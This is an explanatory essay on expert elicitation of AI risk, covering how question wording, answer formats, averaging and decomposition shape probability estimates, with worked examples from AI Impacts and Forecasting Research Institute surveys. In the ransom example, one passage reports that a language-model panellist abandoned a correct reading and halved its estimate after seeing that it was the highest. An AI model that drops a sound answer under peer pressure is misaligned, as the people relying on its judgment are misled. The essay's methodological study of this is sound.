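# Improving expert estimates of AI risk when the questions are ill-defined

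## What expert elicitation is and why AI risk strains it

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Engineers and regulators use it when measurements are scarce. They have used it to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's cooling pipes will break, how hard an earthquake might shake a power plant, and how likely a volcano is to disturb a store of nuclear waste. Over the past decade, researchers have asked experts on artificial intelligence similar questions about harms ranging from fraud to human extinction. The answers often differ by a factor of ten or more. Part of that spread is real disagreement about the future, and part arises because the experts interpreted the questions differently.

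Xing and Morrow's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024, describes elicitation as a way of evaluating and combining what experts already know, which does not necessarily create knowledge. It recommends elicitation where collecting more data is impractical.

### Subjective probability

The word "probability" has two common meanings. A frequentist probability is a rate in past observations. For example, if 3 of every 1,000 valves of one type have failed to close, the probability of failure is 0.3%. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something will happen. One way to measure such a belief is to compare it with a lottery. An expert who gives an event a 10% probability should be equally happy with a prize if the event happens or the same prize if she draws a red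 ball from an urn where 10 of the 100 balls are red.

Holding a subjective probability brings obligations with it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of attempts to put numbers on threats to humanity's survival, explain that the holder starts from a prior belief, revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and has to set out reasons that others can challenge. The theorem is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). Then:

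new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Someone who starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and meets evidence with a ratio of 4 moves to odds of 4 to 19, or 17%. Someone who starts at 0.1% and meets the same evidence moves to 0.4%. Two careful people can therefore read the same papers and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about forty. Beard and colleagues note that priors matter unusually much for extinction because there is so little evidence to revise them with.

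Risk analysts have few observed frequencies to use when estimating AI risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute most of the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge. The historical record is short, and outside researchers often cannot inspect a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers also fit models to data rather than assembling them from parts they designed, so they have no blueprint from which to calculate a failure rate. It is also not obvious who the experts are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had encountered few basic AI safety concepts.

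More data would not remove judgment altogether. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection combined with a failure of biosecurity, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Some critics think eliciting estimates of AI risk is worthless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls an individual's probability of AI doom "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many baseless numbers gives one baseless number. The description fits figures that people offer in interviews. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put the risk at 10–20% and also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving a gut feeling, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. O'Hagan (2019) answers the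 broader charge of subjectivity in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, arguing that every part of scientific work involves judgment, which is subjective, and that judgments should be made as carefully and scientifically as possible. People can also check a forecaster's judgments against events if the questions are resolved in time, but the critics' case is strongest for the gravest AI risks, where the questions are not.

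### Origins at RAND and in nuclear safety

Expert elicitation grew out of the Cold War, when Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND, a US military research institute, asked seven experts in the early 1950s how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. This became the Delphi method. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed its basic features as anonymous opinions, feedback between rounds (usually a statistical summary), and a statistical measure of the group's view. He also reported that answers usually converged. Nuclear regulators took up elicitation to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to count, most prominently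 in NUREG-1150, a study of severe reactor accidents. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, set out its principles, among them diverse experts, training against bias and full documentation. Such principles addressed real criticism. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* recounts that peer reviewers strongly criticised a first elicitation that relied mainly on in-house staff. The team then trained about 40 outside experts, helped them break their judgments into parts, interviewed them one by one and collected about 1,000 probability distributions.

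Reviewers received the second attempt much better, but they were judging the procedure. Nobody could compare the distributions with a long run of reactor accidents, just as nobody could check whether 167 to 360 bombs was right. Rae and Alexander argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts, groups and elicitation techniques all increase people's confidence in a safety analysis, but that greater confidence doesn't mean the estimates are more valid.

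### Bias, noise and calibration

Error in a set of judgments has two parts. Bias is the shared or systematic part, which averaging does not remove. Noise is unwanted scatter, between people or within one person from one occasion to the next. Suppose five experts estimate how many serious AI incidents a regulator will log in a month. They answer 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the count turns out to be 10. Their mean is 16, so the bias is 6. The squared errors are 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100, with an average of 44, and that figure splits exactly:

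mean squared error = bias² + variance = 36 + 8

Averaging the five answers removes the 8 points of squared error that came from noise and leaves the 36 that came from bias. Shendruk's complaint about combining numbers therefore holds for bias but not for noise.

Variation in experts' answers is not all noise. An expert may be unsure for good reason, and two experts may disagree because they know different things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' uncertainty within their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation.

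Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A person is calibrated if about one in ten of the events that she rates at 10% occurs. It is a property of many forecasts together, so one forecast alone cannot show it. The usual measure of accuracy for single yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

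Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and analysts average the score over questions. Take ten questions of which one comes true:

- A forecaster who answers 10% every time scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09.
- One who answers 30% every time scores (0.7² + 9 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.13.
- One who gives 60% to the event that occurs and 5% to each of the others scores (0.4² + 9 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.018.

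The forecaster who always answers 10% is perfectly calibrated here but still does much worse than the one who can tell the events apart. The score also barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. A tenfold disagreement about risk then changes the score by only about 0.0001, so it takes a great many resolved questions to show who was right.

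### Averaging through odds

When experts disagree by large factors, the way of averaging changes the result. Take one expert at 1% and another at 30%. The arithmetic mean is 15.5%. To average through odds, convert both answers, take the geometric mean, and convert back:

1. The odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.4286.
2. Their product is 0.00433, and its square root is 0.0658.
3. The probability is 0.0658/1.0658 = 6.2%.

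The arithmetic mean depends on differences in percentage points, so the high answer dominates it. If the cautious expert's estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, from 15.5% to 15.05%, while the average through odds falls from 6.2% to 2.0%. Neither result is correct by definition. The choice of summary also matters in real surveys. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could quote either figure as what researchers think.

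### Difficult, ill-defined and unresolvable questions

Three faults in questions often get run together, and they need different treatment.

A difficult question has a clear meaning but an unknown answer. Each year the FBI publishes the losses that victims of cyber-enabled crime report to it, which were nearly $21 billion for 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The experts could be badly wrong, but they were all estimating the same published figure.

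A question is ill-defined if two competent people can read it differently and so estimate different quantities. "What is your p(doom)?" is the standard example. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This ambiguity can persist when estimates are cited. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presented his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction.

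Vagueness can make people who agree appear to disagree. The experts who answered 1% and 30% might both think that extinction has a 1% chance and permanent loss of control a 30% chance, but one took "doom" to mean extinction and the other took it to mean loss of control. Averaging their answers gives 15.5%, or 6.2% using the geometric mean of their odds, and neither figure is the probability that either expert assigns to extinction or to loss of control.

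A question is unresolvable if its answer won't be known in time to score the people who answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The question is worded fairly precisely, but most of the panel will die before the deadline, and if the catastrophe does happen, no one will be concerned with scoring forecasts. Conditional questions can also be unresolvable, even over shorter periods. Experts who forecast harm "if AI progress is rapid" can't be scored if progress turns out to be slow.

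Different techniques help with vague, difficult and unresolvable questions. Careful wording reduces vagueness, as does the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol, a group procedure with four steps (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Averaging several estimates helps with difficult questions because random errors tend to cancel out. The estimates can come from a panel or from one person, who either estimates the same quantity more than once (an "inner crowd") or makes a second estimate as someone she often disagrees with would make it (a "disagreeing perspective"). For unresolvable questions, organisers need a substitute for the missing outcome. They may pay for answers under rules that do not depend on the outcome, or test experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Roger Cooke's classical model uses seed questions to decide how much weight to give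 each expert.

Ill-defined questions and difficult questions need different remedies. If a question is ill-defined, asking more experts makes the average steadier, but the average still combines estimates of different quantities. Wording a difficult question more precisely doesn't make experts any less ignorant of the answer, although it does reveal their ignorance.

### How far apart the estimates are

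Recent estimates of AI catastrophe show these faults together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The estimates differ about thirtyfold because the thresholds differ.

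Thresholds also complicate comparisons between panels. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5%, assuming no additional effort to reduce the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%, about seventy times lower. But Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. They also reported means, which a few high answers can pull up. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.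 The published numbers alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI.

Estimates also depend on who answers. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a close variant of the question researchers answered in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a qualification to the question and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and more than two years had passed. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

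Such gaps in estimates change how much a policy appears to reduce risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model of competing AI developers to compare a race with a common rule that limits everyone's speed. In the model, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that probability is 75% at full speed, and by 21 points if it is 25%.

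A better procedure will nearly always change the answers to questions like these. They may converge, as the bomb estimates did, or fall, or spread out. For every technique, we need to know when it reduces error and when it only changes the answers. It is most likely to only change them on easy questions, where the first answers were already good, and on badly specified ones, where there is no single true value for the answers to approach.

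## Writing the question and choosing the form of the answer

Before collecting any numbers, the organiser of an elicitation has to decide what quantity the experts will estimate and in what form they will answer. Both choices can change the answers a lot. In one survey, a change of format shifted the typical estimate by a factor of 750,000.

### The clarity test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen but can't read the organiser's mind. The question is clear if she could answer it without asking what the organiser meant. "Will victims report more than $50 billion of cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI for 2031?" passes because she can look up the published total. "Will there be an AI doom?" fails because she doesn't know what to look for. The test applies to the event and not to its probability, since the clairvoyant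 already knows whether the event will happen.

Recent public estimates of the risk of extinction from AI don't always specify a period or a condition. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives neither. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports the same warning, by Evan Hubinger, with a limit of ten years and the words "without proper safeguards". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

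Dates alone change the comparison. If the yearly risk r is constant, a probability p over n years gives:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Williams's figure then comes to 33% a year and Hubinger's, with the ten-year limit, to about 1%. These yearly risks differ about thirtyfold, although the quoted numbers differ sevenfold. Irving's 50% has no yearly equivalent.

"What is the probability of AI doom?" takes five steps to repair:

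1. Name the event. Of the outcomes that people call "doom", mass death is the easiest to count, so the question becomes: will AI kill a very large number of people?
2. Set a threshold. "Very large" could mean a million or a billion. Will AI kill more than a tenth of the people alive, within five years or less?
3. Specify the cause. Scribner separates people using AI as a weapon from people losing control of it. The two call for different precautions, so they need separate questions. Will AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them kill more than a tenth of the people alive, within five years or less?
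4. Fix the dates, for example from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2050.
5. State the conditions. Experts who hear none have to guess how governments and developers will respond and include the guess in their answer. The organiser can accept this by adding "whatever governments do", or can specify a policy for everyone to assume.

The full question is then "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050, whatever governments do, will AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them kill more than a tenth of the people then alive, within five years or less?" Experts give the probability that the answer is yes. Even a clairvoyant would be unsure how to answer in some cases. For example, a system might wreck the electricity grid and most of the deaths might come from hunger a year later, or a saboteur might have trained the system to disobey its owners. The organiser can list such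 cases and decide whether each counts as a yes before the experts start.

The repaired question is clearer, but it excludes a future in which everyone survives and nobody can overrule the machines. Many people who worry about doom have that future in mind, so it needs its own question. That question will be harder to write because no agency counts losses of control the way agencies count deaths.

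### Conditions and what they imply

A conditional probability is not a forecast of what will happen. To get from one to the other, the expert also needs the probability of the condition C and the risk if C fails:

P(doom) = P(C) × P(doom | C) + P(not C) × P(doom | not C)

Suppose someone accepts Williams's 70% estimate of the risk in a world without regulation or a slowdown, gives that world a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 10% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%. A newspaper that reports the 70% without its condition overstates that person's overall estimate by 30 percentage points.

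The same formula can expose inconsistent answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This figure is presumably the superforecasters', since it is below the experts' original 20%. If so, they can't consistently give the scenario more than a 44% chance (8/18), because a higher chance multiplied by 18% would exceed their overall estimate of 8%. An organiser who also asks for the probability of the scenario can check this and send inconsistent answers back.

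### What the surveys of AI researchers show about wording

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the 2024 results as still to come, so the figures here are mostly from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The organisers randomly assigned different versions of some questions, so apart from chance, any difference between the answers to each version comes from the wording and not from who answered.

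The largest gap concerns the date by which machines can do all human work. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Respondents may have pictured different things, such as a list of separate skills in one case and a surgeon or a teacher at work in the other.

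Repeating a question in the same words allows comparisons over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both groups had come to expect faster progress in AI, but comparing the tasks date from one year with the occupations date from the other would not show how expectations had changed.

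Even reports of the wording effect can misstate the survey questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A long wait between that milestone and the automation of all labour would be reasonable. The gap is hard to defend because the survey set the earlier milestone at every task.

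AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach fixed probabilities, and others estimated the probability at fixed numbers of years. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 40 years. Among those who gave a probability for 40 years ahead, the median was 30%. The two groups should have produced the same curve, since both were estimating the chance of the same milestone over time.

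Analysts then have to build that curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combines the distributions, and both steps require judgement. If a researcher says 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, a curve with two adjustable parameters will usually miss at least one of the points, and the analyst has to choose which misses matter most. A date as distant as 2116 depends heavily on that choice.

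On extinction, the differences were smaller but just as awkward. The organisers used three versions of their question about extinction or permanent disempowerment:

| Cause and period | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no date | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end in disaster, so its probability can't exceed that of disaster from AI advances in general. But the median answer was 10% for the control question and 5% for the general one. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to choose round numbers, and the next one after 5% is often 10%. AI Impacts argues from the question about the next 100 years that the typical researcher puts the risk over all time at 5% or more. By the same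 reasoning, the answers to the control question put it at 10% or more, which doesn't match the answers to the general question.

The survey's organisers had tested their questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each one meant. This is an easy way to find questions that people interpret differently, but it didn't remove all ambiguity. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other bad outcomes in their written comments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that asked 241 language models the general version of the question, word for word. The models' answers can therefore be compared with the researchers', but the same ambiguity affects both.

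Some surveys measure policy preferences instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, a 50% risk, or job losses, so the result can't confirm or contradict a 5% estimate of extinction risk.

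A mismatch between the question and the published answer can be just as misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each of several scenarios. The institute first presented the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to this, and the institute then reworded its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise no one will, gives the same expected share.

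### An ambiguous ransom

A question can contain exact figures and still have two readings. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found an example when they repeated a 2025 study of cybersecurity experts with simulated panels, in which language models play the experts. For one question, panellists estimated the ransom that criminals collect in a ransomware attack, where attackers lock a victim's files and demand money. They did this for attackers with AI help at five levels of capability. The background sheet listed a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do.

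These figures allow two starting points. Among victims who pay, the average is $550,000. Across all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays, it is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Four of the five simulated panellists in each panel started from $165,000, while the human experts answered with the payment by those who pay. Lorenz and Fritz then restated the question to make the condition explicit and ran it again. The medians below are from the first round, before panellists saw each other's answers:

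| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, restated | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, restated | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

Restating the question closed most of the gap at the lowest level for both models, and at every level for GPT-5.1. It made the match slightly worse for Opus at the highest level. The Opus panel had started too low and then assumed a much larger effect from AI than the human experts did. These two errors had partly cancelled out at the highest level, so a comparison at that level alone would have hidden the misreading.

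The simulated panellists had some excuse, because the underlying question was about the average across all successful attacks, which fits $165,000 better. The human experts agreed with one another on the intended reading, but not on the literal one.

Feedback from the group made matters worse. One panellist in the Opus panel had started from $550,000, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after a summary showed that it was the highest. The panel converged by abandoning the intended reading. The one GPT-5.1 panellist with that reading kept its position and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Organisers can look for such splits before they circulate any averages. If the answers form two clusters whose ratio matches a number on the briefing sheet, here 30%, that is a strong sign that people have answered different questions.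 Written explanations may not be enough to reveal the split. The Opus panellists' explanations mentioned only modest improvements from AI, and the $165,000 appeared only in the models' records of their intermediate reasoning. Human experts leave no such records, so it helps to ask them for their starting figure and any arithmetic.

### Very small probabilities

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%. A box that accepts numbers from 0 to 100 also suggests that 1% is about the lowest serious answer. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance may round to 0% or 1%, and either answer is far from their estimate in relative terms.

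AI Impacts describes a survey of the public that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the ordinary format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports a 750,000-fold difference, enough to turn a 5% risk into 1 in 15 million.

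That result could mean that people who write 5% really believe something far smaller. AI Impacts, whose own headline figure is 5%, gives several reasons for doubt:

- A researcher who believes in a tiny risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers gave answers well above 10%, and it is hard to see those as attempts to write a minuscule number.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had not.
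- AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect.

These are good reasons to think that the 5% isn't a typing problem, but they don't settle which format gives more accurate answers. The lightning example gives respondents a hint about the expected size of the answer, just as the 0-to-100 box does. The survey also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Organisers could learn more by using both formats for rare events with known rates, such as deaths from particular accidents, and comparing the errors. A format that works for accidents might still fail for extinction, where no rate exists to remember or work out.

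The form of the answer matters more when organisers combine answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, because that average is very sensitive to low answers. A single answer of exactly 0 makes the average 0, whatever everyone else answers. Organisers should therefore let people enter decimals or "1 in X", show each answer in the other form too ("0.1%, or 1 in 1,000"), and ask anyone who enters 0 whether they mean the event is impossible.

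### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

For a quantity such as a financial loss or a number of attacks, a single estimate doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Experts can give a 90% interval instead, but people usually make such intervals too narrow. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it about 43% of the time. Language models had a similar problem in Lorenz and Fritz's tests. The models' ranges for how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, although the instructions asked only for plausible ranges and set no confidence level.

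Several things narrow the ranges experts give. People who settle on a best guess first tend to adjust too little from it in either direction. People also picture the future in one way and vary the details without asking whether the picture is wrong. A wide range can make experts look ignorant, which they don't like. Few people can also tell 90% confidence from 70% by feel.

The four-part question addresses the first and last of these habits. The expert answers in this order:

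1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Considering the low end first gives the expert a reason to look for evidence in that direction before she settles on a best guess, and she then does the same for the high end. She also rates her confidence in a range she has already chosen, instead of constructing one to fit a prescribed confidence level. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident with the four-part format than when they gave a range for a fixed level of confidence, though they still weren't well calibrated.

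Different experts will report different levels of confidence, so organisers rescale the ranges to a common level. With lowest L, highest H, best guess B, stated confidence C and target level S:

new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert on cybercrime expects reported losses of $50 billion in 2031, with a range of $30 billion to $80 billion and 60% confidence. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives $20 billion to $95 billion. The new range will still be too narrow if the expert is overconfident, for example if their 60% ranges contain the true value only 40% of the time.

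The formula can give impossible probabilities. If an expert gives a best guess of 5% and a range of 1% to 20%, with 50% confidence in that range, the new lower bound is −2.2%. Stretching the range on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), avoids this and gives a range of 0.3% to 47%.

Ranges around probabilities have a deeper problem, because the fourth part of the question, "how confident are you that your range contains the truth?", assumes there is a true value. A clairvoyant knows whether an AI catastrophe happens, but she knows of no "true probability" of it that could lie between 1% and 20%, so for a single event the question fails the clarity test. The organiser can give the range a meaning, for example by defining it as where the expert expects her own probability to be after another month of study. Otherwise, it is better to ask for one probability and the main reasons it could be higher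 or lower. The four-part question works without such a definition for rates and amounts, such as the share of attacks that succeed or next year's losses.

### Splitting a risk into steps

Experts often find the parts of a risk easier to estimate than the whole, and the parts are more likely to pass the clarity test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how much AI changes each one.

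The ransomware sheet supplies baseline figures of 10 attackers and 200 attempts each. Assume, for illustration, that 1% of attempts succeed:

10 × 200 × 0.01 × 0.3 × $550,000 = $3.3 million a year

If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the total triples to $9.9 million. Anyone who disagrees can say whether they dispute the number of attempts or the success rate. Murray and colleagues consider this a main benefit of quantified models, along with being able to compare predicted damage with the damage that later occurs. The ransom ambiguity shows why each factor needs a clear definition. If an expert gives $165,000 as the damage in a model that also multiplies by the payment rate, the rate is counted twice and the total falls from $3.3 million to about $1 million.

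For a one-off event, the steps form a chain of conditional probabilities. One simple chain for AI misuse is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

When a risk is split into a chain of steps, the probability of each step after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Experts easily forget this and estimate each step on its own. Suppose an attack has to pass three safeguards. One attacker in ten is skilled and passes any safeguard 80% of the time, while the others pass 10% of the time. Across all attackers, the chance of passing any one safeguard is 17%, and multiplying 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 gives 0.5%. But the true share that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 5.2%, about ten times higher, because the attackers who reach the last safeguard are mostly skilled. The correct probabilities of passing each safeguard,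 given that the attacker passed the earlier ones, are 17%, 43% and 71%. Murray and colleagues note the same difficulty in attaching probabilities to safety arguments, where simple methods of combining the probabilities often assume independence without justification.

Splitting also multiplies errors. Suppose an expert's estimate of each of four factors is typically off by a factor of two, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Because some of the errors cancel, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. That is an improvement if her direct estimate of the whole would have been off by a factor of ten, but not if it would have been off by a factor of three. If she instead doubles all four factors, the product is 16 times too high. Long chains are especially prone to this kind of error. An expert who puts each of six steps at 70% when the truth is 80% arrives at 12% instead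 of 26%, and a seventh step would increase the relative error.

Multiplying the lowest values from everyone's ranges together gives a figure that is far too extreme. If four independent factors each have a 5% chance of falling below their lowest value, the chance that all four do so is 1 in 160,000. Murray and colleagues instead fit a distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to build a distribution for the total. If the factors tend to rise together, as attempts and success rates might when AI improves, the draws have to reflect that or the final range will be too narrow.

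A model also covers only the paths that its authors thought of. Murray and colleagues choose representative combinations of attacker, target and method because nobody can model them all. The modelled paths therefore probably add up to less than the total risk, even if every estimate is right. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that their approach suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. A shared structure doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the two analyses of laboratory influenza showed.

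Organisers can catch some of these faults by asking experts for the overall probability as well as its components. In the example of the three safeguards, an expert whose separate estimates multiply to 0.5% may also say, when asked directly, that about 5% of attacks get through. She then has to work out which answer is wrong, and in doing so she should think of the skilled attackers.

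## Asking the same expert twice

When an expert gives two different answers to the same question, their average is often closer to the truth than her first answer. This "inner crowd" costs less than a panel, and it may be the only option when very few people know enough to answer, as with questions about the systems of a single AI laboratory.

### Why a second wrong guess can help

Suppose the true value is 40 and an expert guesses 30, then 60. Her guesses are off by 10 and 20, but their average, 45, is off by only 5. The second guess helped, even though it was worse than the first, because it was on the other side of the truth, so the errors partly cancelled. If her second guess had been 20, the average would have been 25, which is further from the truth than her first guess.

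Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out how far off a second guess can be and still improve the average of the two. It has to be closer to the truth than the first guess if both err in the same direction, but it can be up to three times as far away if they err in opposite directions. If the true value is 40 and the first guess is 30, any second guess between 30 and 70 improves the average. If the first guess is 39, only a second guess between 39 and 43 does. An expert who finds a question easy therefore has little to gain from a second guess and can easily end up with a worse estimate.

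### The error of the average

Assume that an expert's two guesses are equally accurate. Each has an error made up of the bias b, which all experts share, and a random part n with a standard deviation of s. The random parts of her two guesses have a correlation of r. The error of the average is then:

b + (n₁ + n₂)/2

Squaring this and taking the mean over many experts gives b² plus the variance of (n₁ + n₂)/2. That variance is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, so:

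mean squared error of the average = b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If an expert's guesses have a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, a single guess has a mean squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. If the random errors in two guesses by the same expert have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the guesses lowers this to 100 + 400 × 0.9 = 460. If the second guess comes from another expert with the same bias but independent random error, it falls to 100 + 200 = 300.

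A correlation of 0.8 means that 320 of the 400 points of variance come from the expert's own steady leaning, such as a habit of expecting fast progress. The other 80 come from how the expert's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Averaging in a second guess halves the 80. Averaging a thousand guesses would remove almost all of it, but the error would still be about 420, compared with 300 from averaging one guess each from two people.

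The formula doesn't apply if the second guess is worse than the first, as it often is. For any two guesses, however:

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (difference between the guesses)²/4

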